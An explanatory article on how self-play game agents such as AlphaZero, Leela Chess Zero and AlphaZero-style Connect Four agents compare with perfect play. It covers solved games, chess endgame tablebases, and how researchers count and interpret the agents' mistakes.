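# How Self-Play Game Agents Compare with Perfect Play in Solved Games and Chess Endgames

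## What is perfect play, and in which games is it known?

Perfect play means choosing, in every position, a move that keeps the best result the player can force. It applies to two-player games without dice or hidden cards, such as chess, Go, Othello, Hex and Connect Four. Every position in these games has a definite result if both sides play perfectly, but for most positions in chess and Go, nobody has worked out what that result is.

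Programs have nevertheless become far stronger than people at these games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play training, which means it learned from games against itself, with no human games to copy.

A self-play program's wins over people don't show how many mistakes it still makes. Counting those mistakes requires the correct result of every move, which researchers know for several smaller games and for chess endings with few pieces. In these cases, they can separate three claims that are often confused: that a program beats every human, that it gets the correct result against a perfect player from the opening position, and that it chooses a correct move in every position. The third is by far the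 hardest to achieve. A program may get the correct result from the opening against a perfect opponent and still misplay positions that the opponent never lets it reach.

### The value of a position

The game value of a position is its result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. The definition works backwards from the end of the game. A finished position has the result the rules give it, and any other position has the value of the best move available to the player whose turn it is, assuming the opponent will also choose the best move. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes this as V(p) = max −V(p·m), where p·m is the position after move m and the maximum is over all legal moves. The minus sign is needed because V is the value for the player about to move, and a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

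Take a position in which White has three moves, Black has two replies to each, and the game then ends.

| White's move | How the game ends after Black's two replies | Value after White's move |
|---|---|---|
| A | White wins, or Black wins | Black wins |
| B | draw, or White wins | draw |
| C | Black wins, or draw | Black wins |

A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. After move A, Black has one reply that loses for Black (−1) and one that wins (+1). A perfect opponent always chooses the win, so A is worth −1 to White. Move B is worth 0 to White and move C is worth −1. White's best result is therefore 0, so the position is a draw and only B keeps it. A and C are mistakes, which are moves that worsen the game value for the player who makes them. White's position is also a decision position, which means that its legal moves lead to at least two different game values and a mistake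 is possible. In other positions, every move leads to the same value, so even a random player chooses perfectly.

Perfect play is known for Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, counted the won, drawn and lost positions at every stage of the game. Of the seven first moves, one wins (the centre column), two draw and four lose. The second player has 28 replies to the four losing moves, and only 10 of them keep the win. A bad first move therefore loses only to an opponent who knows how to answer it, so a program can win many games with moves that would lose to a perfect player.

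### What it means to solve a game

People say that a game is solved in several senses, which differ in how many positions the solution covers.

Hex illustrates the weakest sense of "solved". A game is *ultra-weakly* solved when we know who wins under perfect play but not necessarily how. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the winner is the one whose stones connect that player's two sides. Fabiano and Hayward (2020), in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, recall two old results: a game of Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Because draws are impossible, one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow the same strategy as if moving second, since the extra stone does no harm. Both players would win, which is impossible,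 so the winning strategy must belong to the first player. This argument holds for every board size, but it doesn't show where to put the first stone.

A game is *weakly* solved when we know the value of the opening position and a practical strategy that achieves it from there. Checkers has been weakly solved since 2007, according to *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025). A *strong* solution gives the value of every position that players can reach by legal play, however badly both sides have played. A weak solution provides a perfect opponent for games from the opening, but grading every move an agent makes, including moves in unusual positions, requires a strong solution or something close to it.

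Takizawa proposed a class between weak and strong solutions, called a *semi-strong* solution, which covers every position that can arise when at least one player plays perfectly, whatever the other does. It suits a program that must never make a mistake against a fallible human, and it takes far less computation than a strong solution.

| Positions needed | Connect Four | Othello on a 6×6 board |
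|---|---|---|
| Weak solution | 96 million | 1.34 billion |
| Semi-strong: positions to look up during play | 342 million | 97 million |
| Semi-strong: further positions needed only for the proof | 157 million | 42.9 billion |
| Strong solution | 4.53 trillion | over 4.47 trillion, counting only positions with up to 25 of 36 discs |

The columns are not fully comparable, because Takizawa counted mirror-image positions once in Othello but separately in Connect Four, and gave the Connect Four searches an ideal move order. The gap within a column is still clear: in Connect Four, the strong solution needs about 9,000 times as many positions as the semi-strong one.

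A semi-strong solution does not cover every position needed to grade a trained agent's play. Where several moves are equally good, the definition includes only one, chosen by a fixed rule. An agent that plays a different, equally good move against an opponent who has erred can therefore reach a position the solution does not cover. Positions in which both sides have made mistakes may also be missing, and two imperfect agents often reach such positions.

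### Solving by search: Othello and Hex

Most weak solutions come from alpha-beta search, which works forward from the position being solved. The program follows a line of play to the end of the game, then steps back and tries the alternatives, keeping track of the best result each side has secured so far. These two bounds let it abandon a move as soon as it finds a reply that refutes it. In the small tree above, suppose the search has found that B gives White a draw. If the first reply it tries to A wins for Black, it drops A, because A can no longer improve on a draw. It drops C for the same reason. If it tries the best moves first, the search needs to examine only four of the six endings. With k legal moves per position and games d moves long, ideal ordering cuts the work from about k^d positions to about k^(d/2).

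Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so solvers also store each position's result in a transposition table to avoid searching it again.

Feinstein (1993), in *Amenor Wins World 6x6 Championships!*, solved 6×6 Othello by alpha-beta search. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of enemy discs, which then change colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins. Perfect play on the small board gives the second player a 20–16 win. The computer searched about thirty billion positions over a week and a half to show that the second player wins, and about forty billion over two weeks to find the exact score. According to the notes kept with the solution, *Perfect play in 6x6 Othello from two alternative starting positions*, the program used only 70K of memory. The analysis also includes an example of an inexact move, one that keeps the game value but wins more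 slowly, loses faster or scores less than the best move. If the second player answers with the parallel opening, they still win, but only by 19–17. Whether such a move should count against an agent depends on the researcher's standard.

Thirty years later, Takizawa computed a semi-strong solution of the 6×6 game on a single workstation and released it for anyone to query. An earlier volunteer-computing project reported a strong solution, but Takizawa found no public table from it.

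Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, used a supercomputer to prove that perfect play from the opening on the full 8×8 board ends in a draw. The proof began with a list of the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares (ten discs into the game), counting symmetrical positions once. The Othello program Edax estimated a score for each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 positions that would together prove the opening a draw if their estimated results were correct. To prove those results, a modified version of Edax searched about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares to the end of the game. When a result contradicted its estimate, Takizawa used it to work out which further positions needed solving. The searches covered about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, approved the modification in *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a discussion on a programmers' forum (Delorme,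 2023).

The resulting software is guaranteed not to lose from the opening position, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunders. Edax also takes a long time to solve some positions with 36 empty squares, so looking up the value of an arbitrary middlegame position is impractical. An exact solver here means any program or table that returns the true game value of every position it covers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), which tests trained agents on several games, found no usable exact solver for 8×8 Othello comparable to those for Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. The Connect Four solver in that paper returns the value of any position within a second, and usually within a tenth of a second.

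Hex has been solved on boards with far too many positions for a general-purpose search, such as the 7×7 board, which has about 10^22. Hex solvers recognise *virtual connections*, links that a player can complete even if the opponent moves first, so they can detect a win long before the winning chain is complete. They also fill in cells that cannot affect the result and skip moves that are provably no better than others. With these methods, the solver that Fabiano and Hayward tested solved the 8×8 game that opens in the corner cell a1, a losing move, after creating roughly 100,000 positions.

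Researchers know every winning opening move on Hex boards up to 9×9, and four on 10×10. *Game of Hex* (Pawlewicz, 2015) likewise gives the largest solved boards as 9×9 "with swap rule" and 10×10. Under the swap rule, the second player may take over the first stone instead of replying to it. This cancels the first player's advantage, so perfect play requires knowing the value of every opening. The 10×10 solution shows how to win without swapping but leaves most openings undecided. For Hex boards of general size, researchers still have only the strategy-stealing argument.

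### Solving backwards: Connect Four and chess endgames

Strong solutions usually work backward from the end of the game. Böck's solution of Connect Four first generated all positions with one disc, two discs and so on up to 42, then labeled them in reverse order, starting from the full board. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is drawn if no move wins but at least one leads to a draw, and lost otherwise. Since every move adds a disc, each position's label depends only on positions with one more disc, so a single backward pass labels every position.

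In Connect Four, the first player wins by starting in the centre, and against the best defence the win comes with the 41st disc. Allen and Allis each solved the game in 1988, and in 1995 Tromp built a database of all positions with eight discs, from which a search could solve any later position in seconds. Böck then built a complete table of all 4,531,985,219,092 positions, which people had thought infeasible because of its size. Böck stored whole sets of positions as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions, and used a leaner encoding of the board to fit the solution into 89.6 GB. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core. The table records only whether each position is won, drawn or lost, so finding the fastest win still takes an alpha-beta search.

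Chess endings need a different procedure because pieces can move back and forth, so positions do not fall into layers. An endgame tablebase is a stored table of the game value of every chess position with at most a given number of pieces, kings included. To build one, a program first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The positions still unmarked are draws. The number of passes before a position is marked also measures how far away the win is.

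The tables have to be built in a particular order. A capture leads into a smaller table, so the seven-piece tables must exist before the eight-piece ones can be built. A promoting pawn turns into a piece, so endings without pawns come first, then those with one pawn, then two. *Op1*, an announcement on the chess site Lichess, reports that correct tables for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depend on 175 eight-piece endings. Ignoring promotions to anything but a queen would cut that number to 8, but would give some positions the wrong value.

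Most tablebases store a distance as well as the result, so that a player with a win can make progress instead of moving between winning positions forever. Depth to mate is the number of moves to checkmate. Depth to conversion is the number of moves to a capture or promotion that still wins. Depth to zeroing is the number of moves to the next winning capture, pawn move or checkmate. It exists because of the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Captures and pawn moves are irreversible and reset this count to zero. Minimising depth to mate can turn a win into a draw under the rule, and following depth to zeroing avoids this, though the moves sometimes look odd.

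The standard seven-piece tables, called Syzygy, use this last metric. revoof reports in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that they cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, about a third of a bit per position. One set of files stores results, which an engine can consult while it searches, and another stores distances, which it can use to play out a win. In the longest case, forcing a winning capture takes 1,034 single moves, counting both sides. That position is a draw under the 50-move rule, so the game value of some endings depends on whether the rule applies.

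With eight pieces, the number of positions rises almost a hundredfold, to about 3.8 × 10^16. The tables that Lichess put online with the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky cover 1.3 percent of them, those in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote unless something is captured first. Such positions make up about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games. They include a famous one from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, where Black had only one drawing move, a bishop retreat into the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this, and the table confirms it.

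A full eight-piece set is still a long way off. In *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia and syzygy, 2026), Ronald de Man, who created the Syzygy tables, estimated that a straightforward program would need 37 terabytes of working memory for the largest endings without pawns. By the middle of that year he had written a generator that works from disk and had built some of the smaller tables. According to *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (Koistinen and syzygy, 2026), the rest would require 2,520 tables, around two petabytes of storage, and "many decades" on a single machine. The 792 tables with exactly one pawn would alone take over sixty years if each needed a month. Chess starts with 32 pieces, and perfect play is known only for positions with up to seven and a useful subset of those with eight.

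### How AlphaZero learns and chooses a move

AlphaZero is built around one neural network rather than a complete table or a search to the end of the game. Given a board position, the network produces a policy, which assigns each legal move a probability, and a value estimate, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses repeated simulations to build a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path down the existing tree, adds a new position at the end, gets move probabilities and a value estimate for it from the network, and passes the value estimate back up the path. A formula selects the moves along the path, favouring those with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. Most simulations therefore explore promising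 lines, but some explore neglected ones. When the simulations run out, the program generally plays the move it has visited most. The search budget is the number of simulations allowed for one move.

Training starts from a network with random settings. The program plays games against itself, using the search for both sides, and every position in those games then supplies two targets. The policy should move towards the proportions in which the search visited the moves, and the value estimate should move towards the game's final result. Silver and colleagues express this as an error to be minimised:

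l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value estimate, so the first term penalises bad predictions. The second term is smallest when the policy p matches the search proportions π. The third term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. The improved network plays the next games, and its better searches provide better targets.

Neither of AlphaZero's training targets is the game value. The value estimate is trained to predict z, the result of a game between two imperfect copies of AlphaZero. An exact solver would give the result when neither player makes a mistake. These results agree only to the extent that self-play games end as perfect games would.

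After this training, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then a world-champion program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, Stockfish made at least one mistake in each of the 28 games it lost. We can't tell from the 72 draws whether either side played perfectly, since one side's mistake can cancel out the other's.

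Much of this strength comes from search rather than from the network alone. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports Elo ratings from a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an engine that builds on AlphaZero's design. Each played both with search and on its "raw policy", which means playing the network's top move with no search at all. AlphaZero reached 2470 with 400 simulations per move and 1777 on its raw policy. Leela reached 2858 with search and 2292 without. By the usual Elo formula, AlphaZero's 693-point gap means that its raw policy can expect about 2 points from 100 games against the version with search. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the raw policy found the whole solution 56.1 percent of the time, and the version with search 95.6 percent. An error rate for a self-play agent is therefore hard to interpret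 without knowing how much search the agent used.

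## How do researchers decide that a move was a mistake?

Researchers usually compare the game value before and after the move. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) applied this test to millions of human moves in chess endings with up to six pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) applied it to Leela Chess Zero. Any move that keeps a win counts as correct, however long the win takes. No move can worsen the value of a lost position, so both papers excluded lost positions.

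Without an exact solver, analysts usually judge a move by a strong engine's evaluation. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) reports centipawn loss, the drop in an engine's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, alongside the exact test. Anderson and colleagues avoided such measures because an engine may prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result. The averages can also be hard to interpret. For four-piece positions that Stockfish misplayed and Leela did not, the mean loss was 282 centipawns, with a standard deviation of 1,476.

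### One move, several verdicts

Even with an exact solver, researchers can disagree about whether a move that delays a win is a mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) includes a Connect Four game that an AlphaZero-style agent played against itself. After three discs, the first player held the bottom cells of the third and sixth columns, and the second player held the bottom cell of the fifth. The second player was to move and could force a win. According to the solver's scores, another disc in the fifth column wins with the 40th disc of the game. The agent chose the third column, which still wins, but only with the 42nd and last disc.

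| Yardstick | Verdict on the third-column move |
|---|---|
| Game value | correct, since the position is still won |
| Fastest win | wrong, since the win comes two discs later |
| Regret without a discount | 0 |
| Regret with a discount of 0.99 per move | about 0.014 |
| Error of the value estimate | no verdict, since it does not depend on the move |
| Result against an exact solver | a success if the agent makes no later mistake |
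| Rating anchored at a perfect player | no verdict on a single move |

Regret is the best attainable value minus the value after the chosen move. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* averages it over a fixed set of positions:

Regret(π) = E[V\*(s) − (R(s,a) − γV\*(s′))]

Here a is the move that the agent π chooses in position s, s′ is the position that follows, and V\* is the true value for the player about to move. R is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and γ is a discount that shrinks distant results. With γ = 1, the regret is 0 for choosing a slower win, 1 for turning a win into a draw, and 2 for turning a win into a loss. An average regret of 0.02 could therefore mean that 2 percent of moves turned wins into draws, or that 1 percent turned wins into losses. If γ is below 1, a quick win is worth more than a slow one. With γ = 0.99, the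 fifth column is worth 0.99^36 ≈ 0.696 and the third 0.99^38 ≈ 0.683, and their difference is the regret in the table.

The error of the value estimate concerns what the network predicts, whatever the agent then plays:

MAE = E|V\*(s) − V_θ(s)|

MAE stands for mean absolute error, and V_θ is the network's estimate. If the network scores a won position at 0.4, the error is 0.6 whichever column the agent picks. A network that overrates every position by the same amount has a large error but still ranks the moves correctly. If every estimate were within half a point of the truth, an agent that moved to the most favourable next position would never turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because an average of 0.1 could mean that one estimate in twenty is wrong by 2 points, the difference between a win and a loss.

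Researchers can also let the agent play whole games against the solver and count the games in which it does worse than the value of the starting position. A perfect opponent never makes a mistake that would undo the agent's own, so researchers can learn more about individual moves from this count than from an ordinary match. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, started KataGo, an AlphaZero-style Go program, from 120 won endgame positions in which a draw was impossible. It won 109 games and lost 11. KataGo must have kept the win at every move of the 109 games and made exactly one mistake in each of the other 11, because after that mistake the position was already lost. Where draws are possible, a lost game may contain two mistakes, one that gives up the win and another that gives up the draw.

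An Elo rating converts such results into a distance from perfect play. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400d points above an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d)) points per game. An agent that scores 40 points from 100 games against a perfect player therefore rates about 70 points below it. If the agent scores 50, the gap is zero, even if it would make mistakes in positions that never came up. If it scores 0, the formula gives no finite gap. The rating also depends on how the perfect player chooses among equally good moves, since some are harder for the agent to answer. Ordinary Elo ratings don't measure distance from perfect play, because they compare imperfect players only with one another.

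### Should a slow win count against the agent?

AlphaZero's training rewards faster wins only indirectly, because a shorter game leaves fewer chances to go wrong. A win counts as +1 whether it takes ten moves or a hundred. If two moves both look certain to win, only the policy's move probabilities lead the search to favor one over the other.

Early versions of Leela Chess Zero seem to have behaved this way. In the forum post *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, OliverBr, who wrote another chess engine, describes version 0.24.1 giving away pieces for nothing in won endings, then playing well and winning once the 50-move rule became a threat. This is one user's impression, but Leela's developers also recognised the aimless manoeuvring. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (Leela Chess Zero, 2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the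 game will last. It was added partly so that the search could take the shorter route to a win.

Counting inexact moves as mistakes therefore overstates how badly such an agent does at its own task. Kong and colleagues used the strict standard, under which a move is also wrong if it loses faster than necessary. In their printed game, 8 of the 39 moves (21 percent) fail this standard. Three of them keep the game value, though one wins more slowly and two lose faster. Only the other five (13 percent of all moves) are mistakes.

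*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a master's thesis with the same title as the later paper, describes an older experiment on king and rook against king that shows the same gap. A program built by genetic programming won all 17 test endings against a perfect defender, but needed 11 moves on average where 9 would have been enough.

Speed can still matter. A player who takes too long to win can run into the 50-move rule and draw, and Haque and colleagues left open how often Leela would do this. A lost position is also worth defending for as long as possible against an opponent who might make a mistake. For drawn positions, Anderson and colleagues describe what they call an interesting extension, in which choosing one drawing move could count as a kind of blunder if another would make the opponent much more likely to go wrong. They use the plain game-value test instead.

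### Which positions to test

The error rate depends heavily on which positions are counted. In the printed Connect Four game, the five mistakes are 13 percent of all 39 moves. The player was already in a lost position for 13 of those moves, and leaving them out raises the rate to 19 percent. In at least eight of the remaining 26, every legal move was equally good. That leaves at most 18 decision positions, and the agent erred in at least 28 percent of them.

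Large tests show the same effect. Haque sampled 1,214,165 legal positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. Of these, 830,716 were won or drawn positions where a mistake was possible, and Leela's raw policy erred in 1.857 percent of them. As a share of all the sampled positions, the same mistakes would come to about 1.27 percent.

Sadmine and colleagues skipped lost positions but included endings with a king and bishop or a king and knight against a lone king, which are always drawn. These two endings make up more than two-thirds of their three-piece positions. Leela's raw policy made 196 mistakes in the three-piece set, a rate of 0.13 percent with the drawn endings included and 0.43 percent without them.

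Decision positions still vary in difficulty. A random player errs 5 percent of the time when one of 20 legal moves is a mistake, and 95 percent of the time when only one of the 20 is correct. Anderson and colleagues found many positions at both extremes in human games, and people generally blundered more often as the number of bad moves grew. An error rate is easier to judge when compared with the rate for random moves on the same positions.

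For larger games, researchers have to sample positions. Random play produces strange positions that a strong agent might never reach, and in Connect Four it also tends to end the game early. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* therefore balances its 1,500 randomly reached positions by the number of moves played and the number remaining. It takes another 1,500 positions, closer to those of real play, from games in which the solver plays itself with some random moves.

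Positions from an agent's own games show how well it handles the positions it usually meets, but they are too easy a test of whether it plays correctly everywhere. In 60 self-play games of Connect Four, Kong and colleagues found that 21.5 percent of their agent's moves failed the strict yardstick. In 56 positions reached by random moves, 41 percent failed. The second sample is small, but the difference makes sense because the agent trained on positions like those in its own games, and because full games also include late positions where the player has only one or two legal moves.

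### How small error rates add up

Winning a game takes a series of correct decisions, so a low error rate per move can still spoil many wins. Suppose the agent must get 30 decisions right and errs at each with probability p. If the errors are independent, it spoils the win with probability 1 − (1 − p)^30. Leela's raw policy erred in 1.857 percent of Haque's decision positions, and with 1,600 simulations per move it erred in 0.028 percent:

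1 − (1 − 0.01857)^30 ≈ 0.43

1 − (1 − 0.00028)^30 ≈ 0.008

The raw policy would spoil about 43 percent of wins and the version with search about 0.8 percent, but these estimates combine won and drawn positions. In won positions alone, the raw policy erred 1.137 percent of the time, which would spoil about 29 percent of wins.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is doubtful. Anderson and colleagues found that the difficulty of the position predicted human blunders much better than the player's skill or the time available. If the same is true of programs, their mistakes will cluster in difficult games. Suppose all the raw policy's mistakes fell in one-tenth of its games, at ten times the average rate. It would throw away almost every win in those games and none in the others, so it would lose about 10 percent of its wins instead of 43 percent, with the same average error rate per move.

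The true figure could also be higher than the calculation suggests. Positions sampled evenly from a tablebase differ from those that arise on the way to a win, and a defender who resists as long as possible may steer the game towards harder ones. The number of decisions also varies, and an agent that wins slowly makes more of them. The formula shows why a rate of 2 percent is far from negligible, but researchers need complete games to measure how many wins an agent spoils.

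### What match results leave out

Complete games may cover very few positions. A deterministic player always makes the same move in the same position, so two deterministic players who start from the same position will repeat the same game. Playing a hundred games then provides no more information than playing one, and swapping sides adds only one new game. Haque and colleagues deliberately made Leela deterministic by running its search in a single thread, so that its choices would stay the same from run to run. This suits a test of separate positions but would make a match from one starting position almost useless.

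The common remedy is to start from many different openings. The value-iteration paper uses 406 Connect Four positions after four discs and 128 Hex positions after two stones. An agent that plays both sides from all 406 Connect Four openings still makes at most 15,428 moves, while the game has 4.53 trillion positions.

The choice of openings also affects the measured error rate. An agent that starts from a lost position cannot do worse than the game value, so the game counts as free of error however badly it plays. In Hex, which has no draws, an agent that takes both sides of every opening starts half its games from lost positions, so its error rate per game cannot exceed 50 percent.

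The solver's own play also matters. The Connect Four solver determines how many moves remain until the game ends, so it can delay a loss as long as possible, which gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. The Hex solver determines only who wins, so once all its moves lose, it picks among them arbitrarily and may let the agent win easily.

Kong and colleagues report a case in which self-play games did not reveal the mistakes one of their agents could make. The agent, trained with a solver's help, played Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. On a 10×11 board, it made no mistakes in 60 self-play games from the standard start, but it chose wrongly in six of 35 decision positions reached by random moves.

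Match results can prove that a program is imperfect even when nobody has solved the game. If two perfect players always start from the same position, every game must end with the same result. Haque and colleagues point out that AlphaZero-style programs produce varied results in self-play at chess and Go, so they must make mistakes. The results alone don't show which moves were wrong or how many.

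## How often do trained agents make mistakes in Connect Four?

An agent can make a mistake on its first move in Connect Four, since only the centre column wins and even the two columns beside it only draw. To win against the best defence, the first player has to get up to 21 moves right, including the first.

Trained agents vary widely in how often they make mistakes in Connect Four. In one experiment, AlphaZero-style agents opened in a wrong column in at least 19 of 60 games. In another, a similar agent moved first in 50 games against a perfect solver and won them all. The results differ partly because the agents differed and partly because the experimenters counted different things.

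### Mistakes from the first move on

Kong and colleagues trained a standard AlphaZero-style agent from three random starting points, with 20 rounds of 700 self-play games from each. In their 60 test games, 465 of 2,165 moves (21.5 percent) failed the strict standard, and every game contained at least one such error. The first error came at move 0.87 on average, counting the opening move as 0.

The strict standard and the game-value test agree on the opening move, because only the centre column wins. After a centre opening, the second player is already losing and cannot worsen the game value, but a reply that loses slightly sooner than necessary still counts as the game's first error under the strict standard. A game could therefore fail the strict standard even if neither player made a move that worsened their game value.

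The agent opened in the wrong column in at least 19 and at most 41 of the 60 games, and correctly in the rest. This range follows from the reported average of 0.87 for the move of the first error and its standard deviation of 1.31. Kong and colleagues take the early first error as a sign that the agent cannot find the correct opening move, but these results show only that it often fails to play it.

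The printed game is one of the bad cases. Its five mistakes were the following:

| Disc | Player | Column chosen | Solver's choice | Change in value for that player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 6 | 4 (centre) | win to loss |
| 10 | second | 1 | 4 | win to draw |
| 11 | first | 3 | 1 | draw to loss |
| 14 | second | 3 | 6 | win to draw |
| 22 | second | 4 | 2, 6 or 7 | draw to loss |

The first player won this game with the 39th disc. The mistakes cancelled out, so the winner was the same as under perfect play from the opening position. After the last mistake, all 17 remaining moves matched the solver's choice.

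In this game, only five of the eight moves that failed the strict standard were mistakes. If the same ratio held in all 60 games, mistakes would make up about 13 percent of moves instead of 21.5 percent. But in 814 of the 2,165 positions, the player to move was already lost and could not make a mistake. Excluding those positions raises the estimate back to about 21.5 percent. This estimate is rough because it relies on one game, but the rate is clearly high. In 117 of the 814 lost positions, the player to move went on to win, so the opponent, using the same network, gave up a winning position.

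Some of the errors may be due to chance. If the three trained agents had always played their top choices, they could have produced only three different games, and the reported totals don't fit three games repeated 20 times each. The agents therefore probably picked some moves at random, in proportion to how much they favoured them, which adds errors that their top choices would avoid. Chance can't explain all the errors, because the agent played its top choice throughout the printed game and still made five mistakes.

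The results also come from only three training runs, and the 23 failures in 56 randomly reached positions are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere between 29 and 54 percent. Training with solver labels lowered the failure rate but produced no error-free game in Connect Four either.

Kong and colleagues' agents played no games against people or other programs, so nobody knows whether they were superhuman, although the paper presents its results as evidence of a gap between superhuman and perfect play. Using AlphaZero's training method doesn't guarantee a strong player. The developers of AlphaZero.jl, an open-source Julia version of AlphaZero, said they knew of no Python version that could be trained on a single desktop computer to beat a program looking just two moves ahead. Kong and colleagues' experiment shows that a lightly trained agent can be far from perfect, but not how often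 a superhuman agent makes mistakes.

### Mistakes far from the end of the game

AlphaZero.jl's tutorial, *Training a Connect Four Agent*, counts a move as a mistake only if it worsens the game value. Its agent has a network of about 470,000 parameters and runs 600 simulations per move. The test positions are grouped into sets by stage of the game and difficulty. Beginning positions have at most 14 discs, middle positions have 15 to 28, and end positions have more than 28. A position is "easy" if perfect players would need fewer than 14 more moves to finish the game, and "hard" if they would need more than 28.

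The agent made few mistakes that a player could detect by looking up to 14 moves ahead. It was weaker at long-term decisions and in the opening. The printed game from Kong and colleagues fits this pattern because its last mistake came 17 moves before the end.

Its search budget helps explain the difference. If the agent spread its 600 simulations evenly over seven columns at every turn, it couldn't cover all 2,401 sequences of four moves. It looks further ahead by concentrating on moves the policy favours. Near the end of the game, some of these lines reach a finished game, whose result is certain. In the opening they stop long before that, so the agent has to rely on the network's value estimates.

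An earlier version of the tutorial compared a trained AlphaZero.jl agent with a conventional program that looked five moves ahead and scored positions by a handwritten rule. The agent used a network of about 600,000 parameters, also with 600 simulations per move. It did not learn significantly better openings than the conventional program.

Later versions of the AlphaZero.jl tutorial omit that comparison but still describe the agent as imperfect in openings and long-term play. The description stayed the same when AlphaZero.jl moved to 1.6 million parameters and 5,000 self-play games per round, although the larger agent may well have made fewer mistakes. The tutorial plots the agent's mistake rates but gives no figures in the text.

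These agents also weren't meant to show the best that self-play can do. Their AlphaZero.jl configuration was a scaled-down version of one that developers at the software company Oracle described in a series of articles. Oracle's network was about ten times larger, and its training produced twice as much data per round. The tutorial invites readers to improve on its settings, most of which came from a single guess.

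A more recent experiment suggests that the tutorial's agent is fairly typical of careful small-scale work. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* compared an agent trained with AlphaZero.jl, which used 600 simulations per move, with its own AlphaZero agent, which used 512. The two had similar regret and spoiled a similar share of games against the solver. Training the 512-simulation agent took about two days on one graphics card.

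The same paper tested a simpler agent that learns only to estimate the value of positions and picks the move leading to the position it rates highest. Against the solver, it did about as well as the strongest AlphaZero agents. It also played the 512-simulation agent directly, from both sides of 406 openings, for a total of 812 games, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Two perfect players would each finish on exactly zero, because any points one gained from an opening, the other would win back after they swapped sides. The simpler agent averaged −0.09 points per game, or about −73 points over the match. A single mistake can lower the score by at most two points, so the agent must have made at least 37 mistakes.

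That calculation sets no lower limit on AlphaZero's mistakes, because they may have cancelled out some of its opponent's. But the two agents had similar error rates against the solver, so AlphaZero was probably not perfect either.

### Whole games against a perfect opponent

Agents look much better when they only have to win from the opening position. In *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning*, Scheiermann and Konen (2022) trained an agent that uses 140 lookup tables instead of a deep neural network. Each table covers eight adjoining cells of the board and stores a weight for every pattern of discs in those cells. The agent judges a position by adding up the weights of the patterns it contains. It learned the weights from six million self-play games without tree search, and used Monte Carlo tree search only in its test games.

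The trained agent played against a near-perfect program that combines alpha-beta search with a precomputed opening book. In a losing position, the program chooses the move that delays the loss longest. Moving first, the agent won 91 of 100 games without tree search, drew 2 and lost 7. With 1,000 simulations per move, it won 99 and lost 1.

The web page *AlphaZero* describes a course project that used AlphaZero.jl to train a network with 1.67 million parameters and then played it against a perfect solver. From the tenth training round on, the agent won all 50 games in which it moved first. It lost all 50 in which it moved second, because a perfect first player always wins. Without search, the same network won 21 of 50 games as first player. A network with 93,000 parameters won 45 of 50 games as first player when it used search.

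The formula for how errors add up over a game can be turned round to give a rough error rate per move. An agent that makes 21 moves as first player wins a share (1 − p)^21 of its games, and solving for p gives the last column:

| Agent | Tree search | Wins moving first | Implied mistakes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheiermann and Konen, lookup tables | no | 91 of 100 | 0.45% |
| Scheiermann and Konen, lookup tables | yes | 99 of 100 | 0.05% |
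| *AlphaZero*, 1.67 million parameters | no | 21 of 50 | 4% |
| *AlphaZero*, 93,000 parameters | yes | 45 of 50 | 0.5% |
| *AlphaZero*, 1.67 million parameters | yes | 50 of 50 | 0 observed, at most about 0.3% |

The last row gives an upper limit because an agent that spoils one game in 17 would still win 50 in a row about 5 percent of the time. This limit and the rates for the lookup tables assume that the players did not keep repeating the same games.

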